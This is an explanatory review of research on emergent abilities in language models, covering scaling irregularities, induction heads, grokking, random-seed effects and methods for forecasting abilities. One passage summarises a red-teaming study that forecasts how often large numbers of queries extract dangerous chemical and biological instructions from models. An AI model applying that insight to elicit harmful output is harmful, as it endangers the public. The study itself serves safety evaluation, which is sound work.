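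*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of abilities appearing abruptly. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal representations during training.

### When only the complete answer counts

A jump created by the metric may still matter to the person using the model. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of 100 + 278. An answer of 376 is much closer to the truth than −9.34, and a metric that treats them alike hides that difference. Wei has replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, which is the case for someone adding up a bill.

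The same applies to long tasks in which one mistake spoils the result. If a task has 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task 8 per cent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it 61 per cent of the time. Someone who checks only whether the task succeeds would see a sudden new ability, although the error rate per step has only fallen from 5 to 1 per cent. This arithmetic would not hold exactly for models that can detect and correct their own mistakes.

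The success rate does rise steeply, and the consequences are as real as if something had changed abruptly inside the model. But if the underlying error rate is falling smoothly, someone who measures it may be able to predict the rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not shown how to predict which metrics would jump, or when. Jumps are easier to explain afterwards than to forecast, and developers' forecasting methods have a mixed record.

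### Irregular is not the same as abrupt

Performance on a task can also be hard to predict even without a sudden gain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. They checked whether each score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, which would let researchers extend results from small models to larger ones. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, followed such a line, and the other 28 fell into five groups.

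| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but individual models are scattered widely around the trend |
| Trendless | It shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a steep rise |

Only the breakthrough group resembles an emergent ability, so the 61 per cent of tasks that scaled irregularly is not an estimate of how often abilities appear abruptly. For a developer worried about dangerous abilities, a breakthrough can produce a capability that small models gave no reason to expect, while inverse scaling means that a forecast based on general progress would overestimate the model's ability.

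Some irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. The teams had trained models on some of the same text, but their model designs, question wording and sometimes number of answer options differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's improved steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend did appear in the other team's results, which covered a wider range. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

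The text used to measure the loss can even change which models seem better. Lourie and colleagues used a test of answering questions in conversation to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both collections of web text. When they measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss. When they measured the loss on computer code, the ranking reversed. They plotted the scores on SIQA, one of the ten shared tasks, but did not analyse them because a version of the testing software had contained wrong answers.

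The 39 per cent thus measures how well scaling laws predict scores under current practice. Better methods might raise it, because part of the unpredictability comes from the experiments rather than the models. A smooth curve in one study does not guarantee a smooth curve in another, so a developer who wants to rely on a trend has to check it with its own models and its own version of the test.

Wei and colleagues found smooth or predictable scores on 28 per cent of tasks, Lourie and colleagues on 39 per cent, and Du and colleagues on 67 per cent. These figures come from different tasks and rules, so averaging them would mean little. Together they suggest that steady improvement is common but cannot be assumed for any particular ability. A rate of about a third for emergent abilities is reasonable for BIG-Bench under the scoring rules its contributors chose, but it is probably too high as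 an estimate of how often something changes abruptly inside a model.

### Should we expect more of them?

Researchers have not settled how many abilities appear abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities much as Wei and colleagues did, but adds that researchers dispute whether they appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 safety report that particular capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that nobody yet knows whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

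One example is a sharp improvement in adding large numbers once users prompted models to work step by step. This improvement came from a change in prompting, so a model can make it without growing. Size still matters, because step-by-step prompting helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only once the model had about 68 billion parameters. A developer who tests a larger model with older prompts could therefore miss an ability that the model already has.

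Jacob Steinhardt, from whom Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence, argued in 2022 that we should expect qualitative changes as AI systems grow, even if we cannot say which. He compared this to uranium, which sustains a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. He identified four such changes in AI, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that they were becoming more frequent. If he is right, forecasters who extend past trends should also expect trends to break more often.

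Four examples are very few to support such a trend, and Steinhardt acknowledged that selection and recency bias had probably affected his list. He also used "emergence" for both gradual and sharp changes. For instance, people can gradually specialise in more trades as a town grows. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect new kinds of ability than to expect them to appear without warning.

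One of his own examples, statistical translation, came with plenty of warning. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed translating languages by statistics in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. Such a model needs a lot of translated text. In 2021 dollars, storing a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, so anyone who followed storage prices could have seen that Weaver's idea was becoming practical.

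## Why does an ability appear suddenly during training?

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can test these checkpoints to see when a single model gains an ability. This avoids the gaps between model sizes that make some jumps look larger than they are. The ability whose arrival researchers understand best is a simple one, continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

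### A skill with two parts

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose layers contain units called attention heads. For each token in a text, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the mixture to the next layer. During training, each head develops its own way of assigning weights, such as giving nearly all the weight to the previous token.

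*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together copy patterns. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" later appears again. A head in an early layer has already added to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as having followed "Mrs". In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, gives most of its weight to words whose record matches the current word. Here the match is "Dursley", so the head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The same steps work for any two tokens, even random ones. An ordinary model with one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output.

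Neither head can copy patterns without the other, and this can delay both. As a simplified illustration, let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the two parts, each between 0 and 1, and let the skill equal *a* × *b*. If training works by gradually reducing the squared error (1 − *ab*)²/2, then

speed at which *a* grows = *b* × (1 − *ab*),

and the same holds for *b* with the letters swapped. While one part is close to zero, the other hardly improves. If both start at 0.01, the skill takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10 per cent and only another 2.2 to reach 90 per cent. If both start at 0.001, the first stage takes 5.8 units and the second still takes 2.2. A skill with only one part would improve fastest at the very start, so it would have no plateau.

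Olsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra text. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15, meaning that the extra text multiplied the typical probability of the right token by less than 1.2. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, a factor of about 1.5, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

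Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the gain. When the researchers changed the models' design so that a single head could use information about the previous token, one-layer models acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the gain. The researchers did not switch them off in their largest models, so the evidence there is mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the gain appeared.

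Induction heads improve so many predictions that the average loss shows a small bump when they form. Most abilities affect too few predictions to leave a visible bump. If 1,000 skills each account for a thousandth of the fall in loss and appear at different times, the average loss falls smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly.

A model's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in any one part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became better at copying, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A simpler method can also delay the learning of a better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, small transformers first predicted each token from how often it had appeared in the text so far. They then switched rapidly to the correct method, using how often each token had followed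 the current one. The experiments suggest that the simpler method had delayed the switch.

### How grokking differs

"Grokking" originally meant a long delay between memorising and generalising, though people often use it for any sudden gain. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Such a network soon gets its training sums right but stays near chance on sums it has not seen. Its score on new sums rises sharply much later, long after training loss has become low. With induction heads, in contrast, training loss drops when the ability appears.

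Researchers who looked inside such a network found that it first memorised the answers, then gradually developed a general method, based on trigonometry, during the plateau. One explanation is that the general method eventually replaces memorisation because it works with smaller weights, and training penalises large ones.

It is unclear how much grokking matters for large language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent work has found it in large-scale pre-training, with different abilities generalising at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more cautious. It says that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in narrow tasks and have not shown that the numbers from those tasks apply to pre-training. This caution seems right, because grokking experiments typically train on a small set of examples thousands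 of times, which is very different from training on much of the internet.

### The same model with a different seed

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. In one experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Among models with three or more layers, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped from failure to success.

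An example shows how this can look like a sudden jump. Suppose we train ten models at each of five sizes, and each model either succeeds and scores 90 per cent or fails and scores 2 per cent.

| Size | Successful runs out of ten | Average score of all ten | Score if only one is trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 7 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

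The average score rises steadily with model size, but anyone who trains one model of each size will see a jump from 2 to 90 per cent at some point. There is a 76 per cent chance that the score jumps only once, as in the last column. Otherwise, it falls back at least once on the way up. The jump could come at any of the four steps. A developer who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing the ability at size 2 would have to train 14 models of that size.

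Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by its highest loss on any token, which changes smoothly, and the runs still formed two groups. The split therefore does not come from the scoring rule, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues explained many jumps.

Pre-training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5, an existing language model. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the text, versions with 0.5 billion weights fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25 per cent or more, where 25 per cent is the score for guessing. Versions with 1.5 billion weights all scored around 25 per cent or higher. However,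 a score near zero meant that the model had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split reflected differences in learning the format more than differences in knowledge. The 80 versions also started with mostly the same weights, which makes this weaker evidence than 80 separate pre-training runs.

Larger models did not always do better. In a counting task, wider models at first succeeded less often than narrower ones, although the runs that did succeed kept improving. In another task, models had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. Models with three layers scored around 70 per cent. Those with six layers applied a rule more consistently. Most learned the English rule and scored 100 per cent, but some always moved the first auxiliary verb, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and scored zero.

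Large differences between seeds may also be unusual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which most runs acquired abilities at similar stages and a few differed substantially. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected runs to split, so their results show that luck can produce a sudden gain but not how often it does.

### What changes inside the model

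In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind such sudden gains. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds at each size. They tested whether the models could copy a string, complete a word that had appeared before, continue a numbered list, and name the correct one of two people in a sentence. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other token.

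Some of the smaller models never succeeded at the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, though the timing still varied with the random seed. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run.

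The researchers then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the same text through both, but replaced the attention weights of selected heads in the earlier model with those from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. They first tested each head separately and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the top 16 together closed most of the gap between the two models. In the sentence about two people, for instance, the earlier model gave much of its attention to "John", while the later one gave most of it to "Mary", the right answer. Apparently the earlier model could already do the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right pattern of attention.

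This is good causal evidence, but on a small scale. The researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same text they were testing, which makes a large effect more likely, and they used only one text for each task. When they tried several texts for the copying task, the same model learned to complete them at different points in training. The overall score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one question.

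Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which they knew it. In one, a model saw a row of random zeros and ones, and each digit of the answer depended on whether a particular subset of them contained an odd number of ones. Knowing all but one of the relevant digits gives no information about the answer, so a model gains little from getting the pattern partly right. With 8 digits, the models could learn the task however many were relevant. With 16 it was harder, especially when about half were relevant, and with 32 they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless just one digit mattered or all of them did. The number of possible patterns probably explains much of this. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 digits out of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose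 them all.

In the other task, the next colour of each cell in a row depended only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Although this pattern is simple, the models went longer without progress on longer rows, and with 512 cells they made none in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention heads towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. Adding more heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

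If real text works the same way, we should expect abrupt gains especially in tasks that depend on a few details scattered through a long document. But in the tasks tested, the relevant positions were fixed, whereas in real text they depend on what the words mean. The Pythia experiments also covered only elementary skills learned during pre-training by models with fewer than a billion weights.

### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

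Post-training can also produce sudden gains, partly for a simpler reason. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem and training raises the probability of the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model on programming puzzles based on the computer game *Manufactoria*, written in a new programming language so that no model could have seen the solutions. The model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion weights and at first solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no difference. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its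 success rate climbed rapidly to nearly 100 per cent.

The training settings show why the wait can be long. Each step used 48 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the model solves a puzzle about once every 13 steps. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it solves about 7 of the 48 puzzles at least once in each step, and at 10 per cent, about 39. Each success makes further ones more likely, so progress speeds up.

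Sun and colleagues saw a similar jump when the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate rose from near zero to 70 per cent at around step 200. On a harder set of *Manufactoria* puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with rewards for partial success. Sun and colleagues call the jumps grokking, a term that usually refers to a delay between memorising the training data and generalising from it. The jumps don't fit that description, because the training reward itself was flat before it rose.

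The choice of training problems affects how abruptly a model improves. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer mathematically and trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the problems became harder in small steps, each level prepared the model for the next and progress was steady. When there were large gaps in difficulty, scores on the harder problems either jumped after a long plateau or never rose. A developer can therefore make some jumps less likely by including problems of intermediate difficulty, if such problems exist.

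Chance also affects whether an ability appears. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models of up to 85 million weights in an artificial world. The models learned a new action only if enough early groups of attempts were likely to include a success with it, and near that threshold the outcome depended on chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large differences between random seeds in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Even when they assigned rewards at random, regardless of which answers were right, four of eight runs from one checkpoint rose from 13.5 per cent on arithmetic problems to between 59 and 77.5 per cent. The effect was unstable, and at some other checkpoints random rewards lowered the average score.

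Mao and colleagues also compared two checkpoints that both scored 3.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. After the same amount of training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other 55 per cent. A low score before post-training is therefore weak evidence that a model will still lack the ability afterwards.

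## Can developers predict an ability before a model has it?

A low score may rise later, so developers need other evidence. Researchers have tried extrapolating from the scores of weaker models, training small models on the task itself, calculating how likely an output is before anyone has seen it, and watching for the parts of an ability to form during training.

### Extrapolating from weaker models

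In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used 56,143 past BIG-bench results, from six families of models, to train a small neural network that predicts a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers hid some results at random, the predictions accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores. That test was fairly easy, because a model's score with two examples in the prompt is usually close to its scores with one and three. In a harder test, they hid all of certain families' scores on certain tasks. The training data still included those families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the hidden tasks, and the figure fell to 86 per cent.

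In the random test, the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent were almost as predictable as the rest (94 per cent against 95). Modified arithmetic was one of the five most predictable tasks, even though scores on it jump, probably because the network's training data included the same jump in other models or with other prompts. Such predictions help a developer who is catching up with a rival, but not the developer whose model will be the first to have the ability. Ye and colleagues found it hard to predict results for models larger than those in the training data. In the harder tests, the network also tended to overestimate results, and it sometimes predicted jumps that did not occur.

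A developer can also train a series of small models and extrapolate to a larger one of the same kind. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did this with models of 11 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted a scaling law for the loss *L*, and then a curve relating the loss to the share of questions that a model gets wrong:

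error rate = *ε* − *k* × e<sup>−*γL*</sup>,

where *ε*, *k* and *γ* are constants estimated from the smaller models. They used it to predict the error rate of a model that took 20 times as much computation as the experiments behind the forecast, and repeated the test for three collections of training text. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the true error rate.

| What they predicted | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
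|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 80% | 26% | 82% |

Averages are easier to predict partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 17 forecasts each miss independently by about *s*, their average misses by about *s*/√17, or roughly a quarter of *s*. Most of the gaps in the table are larger than that, perhaps because the curve for a single task often has a different shape from the one the formula assumes. But an average can also hide a jump on one task. If one of 17 scores rises from 0 to 50 per cent, the average rises by only about 3 points.

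The accuracy of the prediction for the average also depends on the choice of tasks and models. Gadre and colleagues used tasks on which at least one small model already scored ten points above chance, so they were not predicting abilities that small models lacked. When they left one model with 1.4 billion weights out of the calculation, the error on the RedPajama average grew from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent.

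### Using other developers' models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves. They found that the scores largely rise and fall together. A single number for each model, roughly a weighted average of its scores, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three numbers explained about 97 per cent. Within a family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. To predict the score on some other task from the three numbers, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 47 weaker models and tested it on the 30 stronger ones.

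The method worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models to compare, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the weaker models' scores were enough to predict where the curves would climb. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, and found that they still fitted, even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. This is stronger evidence than a test on old results, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that did not yet exist.

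However, some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance on these tasks. On two arithmetic tasks, many of the weaker models were close to perfect, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to make the test harder. They could choose a new cutoff because they already knew where scores rose. A developer whose models' scores are still flat does not know whether the rise is near or far off.

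All these curves assume a particular shape, but Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to learn the shapes from 144 past training runs. The network receives the scores from the first fifth of a new run, along with the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 words of text, and predicts the remaining scores. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. Predictions from S-shaped curves were off by 3.6 points, even though the researchers had given them the true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new random seeds of familiar models.

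The network also gives a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80 per cent of the results and contained 78 per cent, so the stated uncertainty was about right. However, many of the scores hardly varied, which made a small average error easier to achieve. On the MMLU exam, a forecaster who always guessed the average score of past models would have been off by only 3.9 points. A forecaster can therefore have a small average error and still miss a rare jump in scores.

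### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

Some researchers have concluded that experiments on models with fewer than about 100 million weights are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this unreliability to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. They could not find a usable law when they tried 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256.

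Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would include a good one 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent of the time for the larger. A thorough search with the smaller model still takes little compute, since training one model with a billion weights takes about as much compute as training 65,000 models with 4 million.

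Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable far beyond the data used to fit it. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same law several times from separate samples of training runs. The estimates agreed closely at the measured sizes but diverged at much larger ones, because small errors grew with distance from the data.

These laws also predict loss, not abilities. Models trained on the same text tend to have the same abilities at the same loss, so a researcher can use small models to decide which design is better. But this doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached. In the earlier study of 46 tasks, only 39 per cent scaled predictably. Changing the training text also breaks the link between loss and abilities, so a developer who adds a lot of computer code, for example, can't rely on the old relationship to predict the new model's programming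 ability.

### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes the jump in scores appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the jump further. They used this to forecast when a model would succeed without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, found the loss at which scores began to rise in each case, and extrapolated back to almost no examples. The formula for the threshold is

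*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants estimated from the experiments.

Suppose models start to succeed at a loss of 2.1 after 8,000 examples and at 2.0 after 1,000. If every eightfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, the threshold for an ordinary prompt with five examples is about 1.75. The scaling law for the loss then gives the model size needed to reach it.

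Snell and colleagues made their forecasts from checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold, and their forecasts for all four tasks did. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

| Task | Computation at the jump compared with computation at the earliest successful forecast |
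|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If an ability like those tested by MMLU were going to appear at the very end of a training run, a developer could expect a usable forecast about a quarter of the way through. For an ability like those tested by CommonsenseQA, the developer would have to wait until about halfway. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because on GSM8K the method succeeded, failed when the forecast was made slightly later, and then succeeded again. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted scores across a thousandfold increase in computation, but only for abilities its smaller models already showed.

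The researchers also tried the method on a harder set of programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed. The standard for success is loose, since the forecast threshold was only 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion model, and an error of 0.1 in the loss at that scale would make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of more than two.

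To forecast a dangerous ability this way, the developer has to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models to do it, which produces models that need guarding. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also help less with long tasks that combine many skills. Still, if a weak model succeeds after a few hundred examples, the developer learns that anyone else who can fine-tune the model could get the same result, which is useful to know whether or not the forecast is accurate.

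### Estimating outputs that nobody has seen

A finished model can already produce some behaviours that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Testers can still measure the chance of an output that has never appeared, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested.

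Most queries have almost no chance of producing dangerous instructions, and much of the risk comes from a few that are unusually effective. The more queries people send, the more effective the best of them is likely to be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest probabilities follow one of its standard patterns, the Gumbel distribution. If *p* is the chance that the worst of *n* queries produces the behaviour, then

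−log *p* = *c* × *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where they estimate *b* and *c* from the ten worst queries in the test.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries would produce dangerous instructions once in a million attempts (10<sup>−6</sup>), and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the results are as follows.

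| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of success with the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing dangerous. But among a million queries, at least one would probably produce dangerous output about once in 15 attempts.

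Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

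A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the worst ones, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues assumed that people would send the same kinds of query after release as the testers did before it. They did not test what happens when the mix changes, although attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, while the most popular models answer billions a day. The method also applies only to a single finished model. It can show that the model will sometimes do something its developer has never seen it do, but not what the next version will be able to do.

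### Watching the parts form

If an ability has several parts, one of them may form before the ability shows in the model's output. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, using the ability to copy earlier patterns. Copying relies on an induction head, which needs another head to have recorded which word came before each word. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and set an alarm to go off when the recording head's score passed a fixed level. The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the models learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy, about 15 per cent of the training needed to reach that point.

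A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that a warning would leave time to act.

Howe also checked for false alarms by training fifteen models that could never learn to copy, and none set off the alarm. Ten trained on text with no repetition, which gave them nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head.

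Howe then designed a harder language, in which keeping track of the previous word was useful even without copying. The recording head formed in all ten runs where copying was blocked, so the simple rule gave a false alarm every time. A combined rule, which also required slight signs of copying in the model's output, gave none. In ten runs where the models did learn to copy, the combined rule gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps and ranked the runs perfectly. But with only ten blocked runs, a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 26 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of giving no false alarms. For the 33 blocked runs in all of Howe's copying experiments, the corresponding rate is about 9 per cent.

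The lead time also depends on how the developer trains the model. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it, so always predicting the ability 975 steps after the alarm would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after about 84 per cent of the steps needed to reach the ability. Howe therefore switched to a rule that multiplies the alarm's step number by between 1.11 and 1.36, so an alarm at step 10,000 means the ability should appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. The new rule was right in all five runs of a fresh test with a different learning rate.

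These were small models, and researchers already knew how the ability worked. Howe found the same order of events in checkpoints from three families of public models with up to a billion weights, but could not measure false alarms there. A company training a very large model usually has only one run and no blocked versions to compare it with. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which internal change to look for. In Howe's separate experiments on grokking, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms in ordinary runs failed when the training method changed.

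### What a developer has to know first

| Method | What it needs, besides a test for the ability | How far ahead it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating scores | Weaker models that already do slightly better than chance | 20 times the computation for an average of 17 tasks, with much larger errors on single tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Weak models and training examples of the task | About 2 to 4 times the computation |
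| Extrapolating rare outputs | A finished model and a realistic sample of queries | Up to about 1,000 times as many queries |
| Watching for precursors | A known precursor, and ideally runs in which the ability cannot form | About the last sixth of the training needed to reach the ability |

A developer can extrapolate scores or fine-tune older models before starting a large training run, watch for precursors during the run, and estimate how often rare outputs will occur before release. Only fine-tuning and watching for precursors can help while the score is still flat, and they give the least notice.

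All four methods work only for an ability that somebody has already thought of. Nobody can collect training examples for a task they haven't imagined, recognise it in a model's output or look for its parts inside the network. General measures give a vague warning at best. If the main number that Ruan and colleagues calculate from benchmark scores rises sharply, the model will probably also be better at tasks that nobody has listed, but forecasters can't tell from it which tasks those are. OpenAI could not have used any of these methods to foresee that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from examples in a prompt unless somebody had first thought to test for it.

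## What have finished AI models turned out to do that nobody planned?

OpenAI did not plan GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from examples in its prompt, but it tested for the ability and found it before release. In 2019 the previous model, GPT-2, had translated a little when its prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences, and one aim of the GPT-3 project was to find out whether a much larger model would make better use of such examples. Outside researchers overstated the case when they later wrote that nobody had anticipated the ability.

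We can ask the same questions about other models: did the developer train for the ability, did the developer forecast it, who discovered it, and was that before or after release?

### Two early cases

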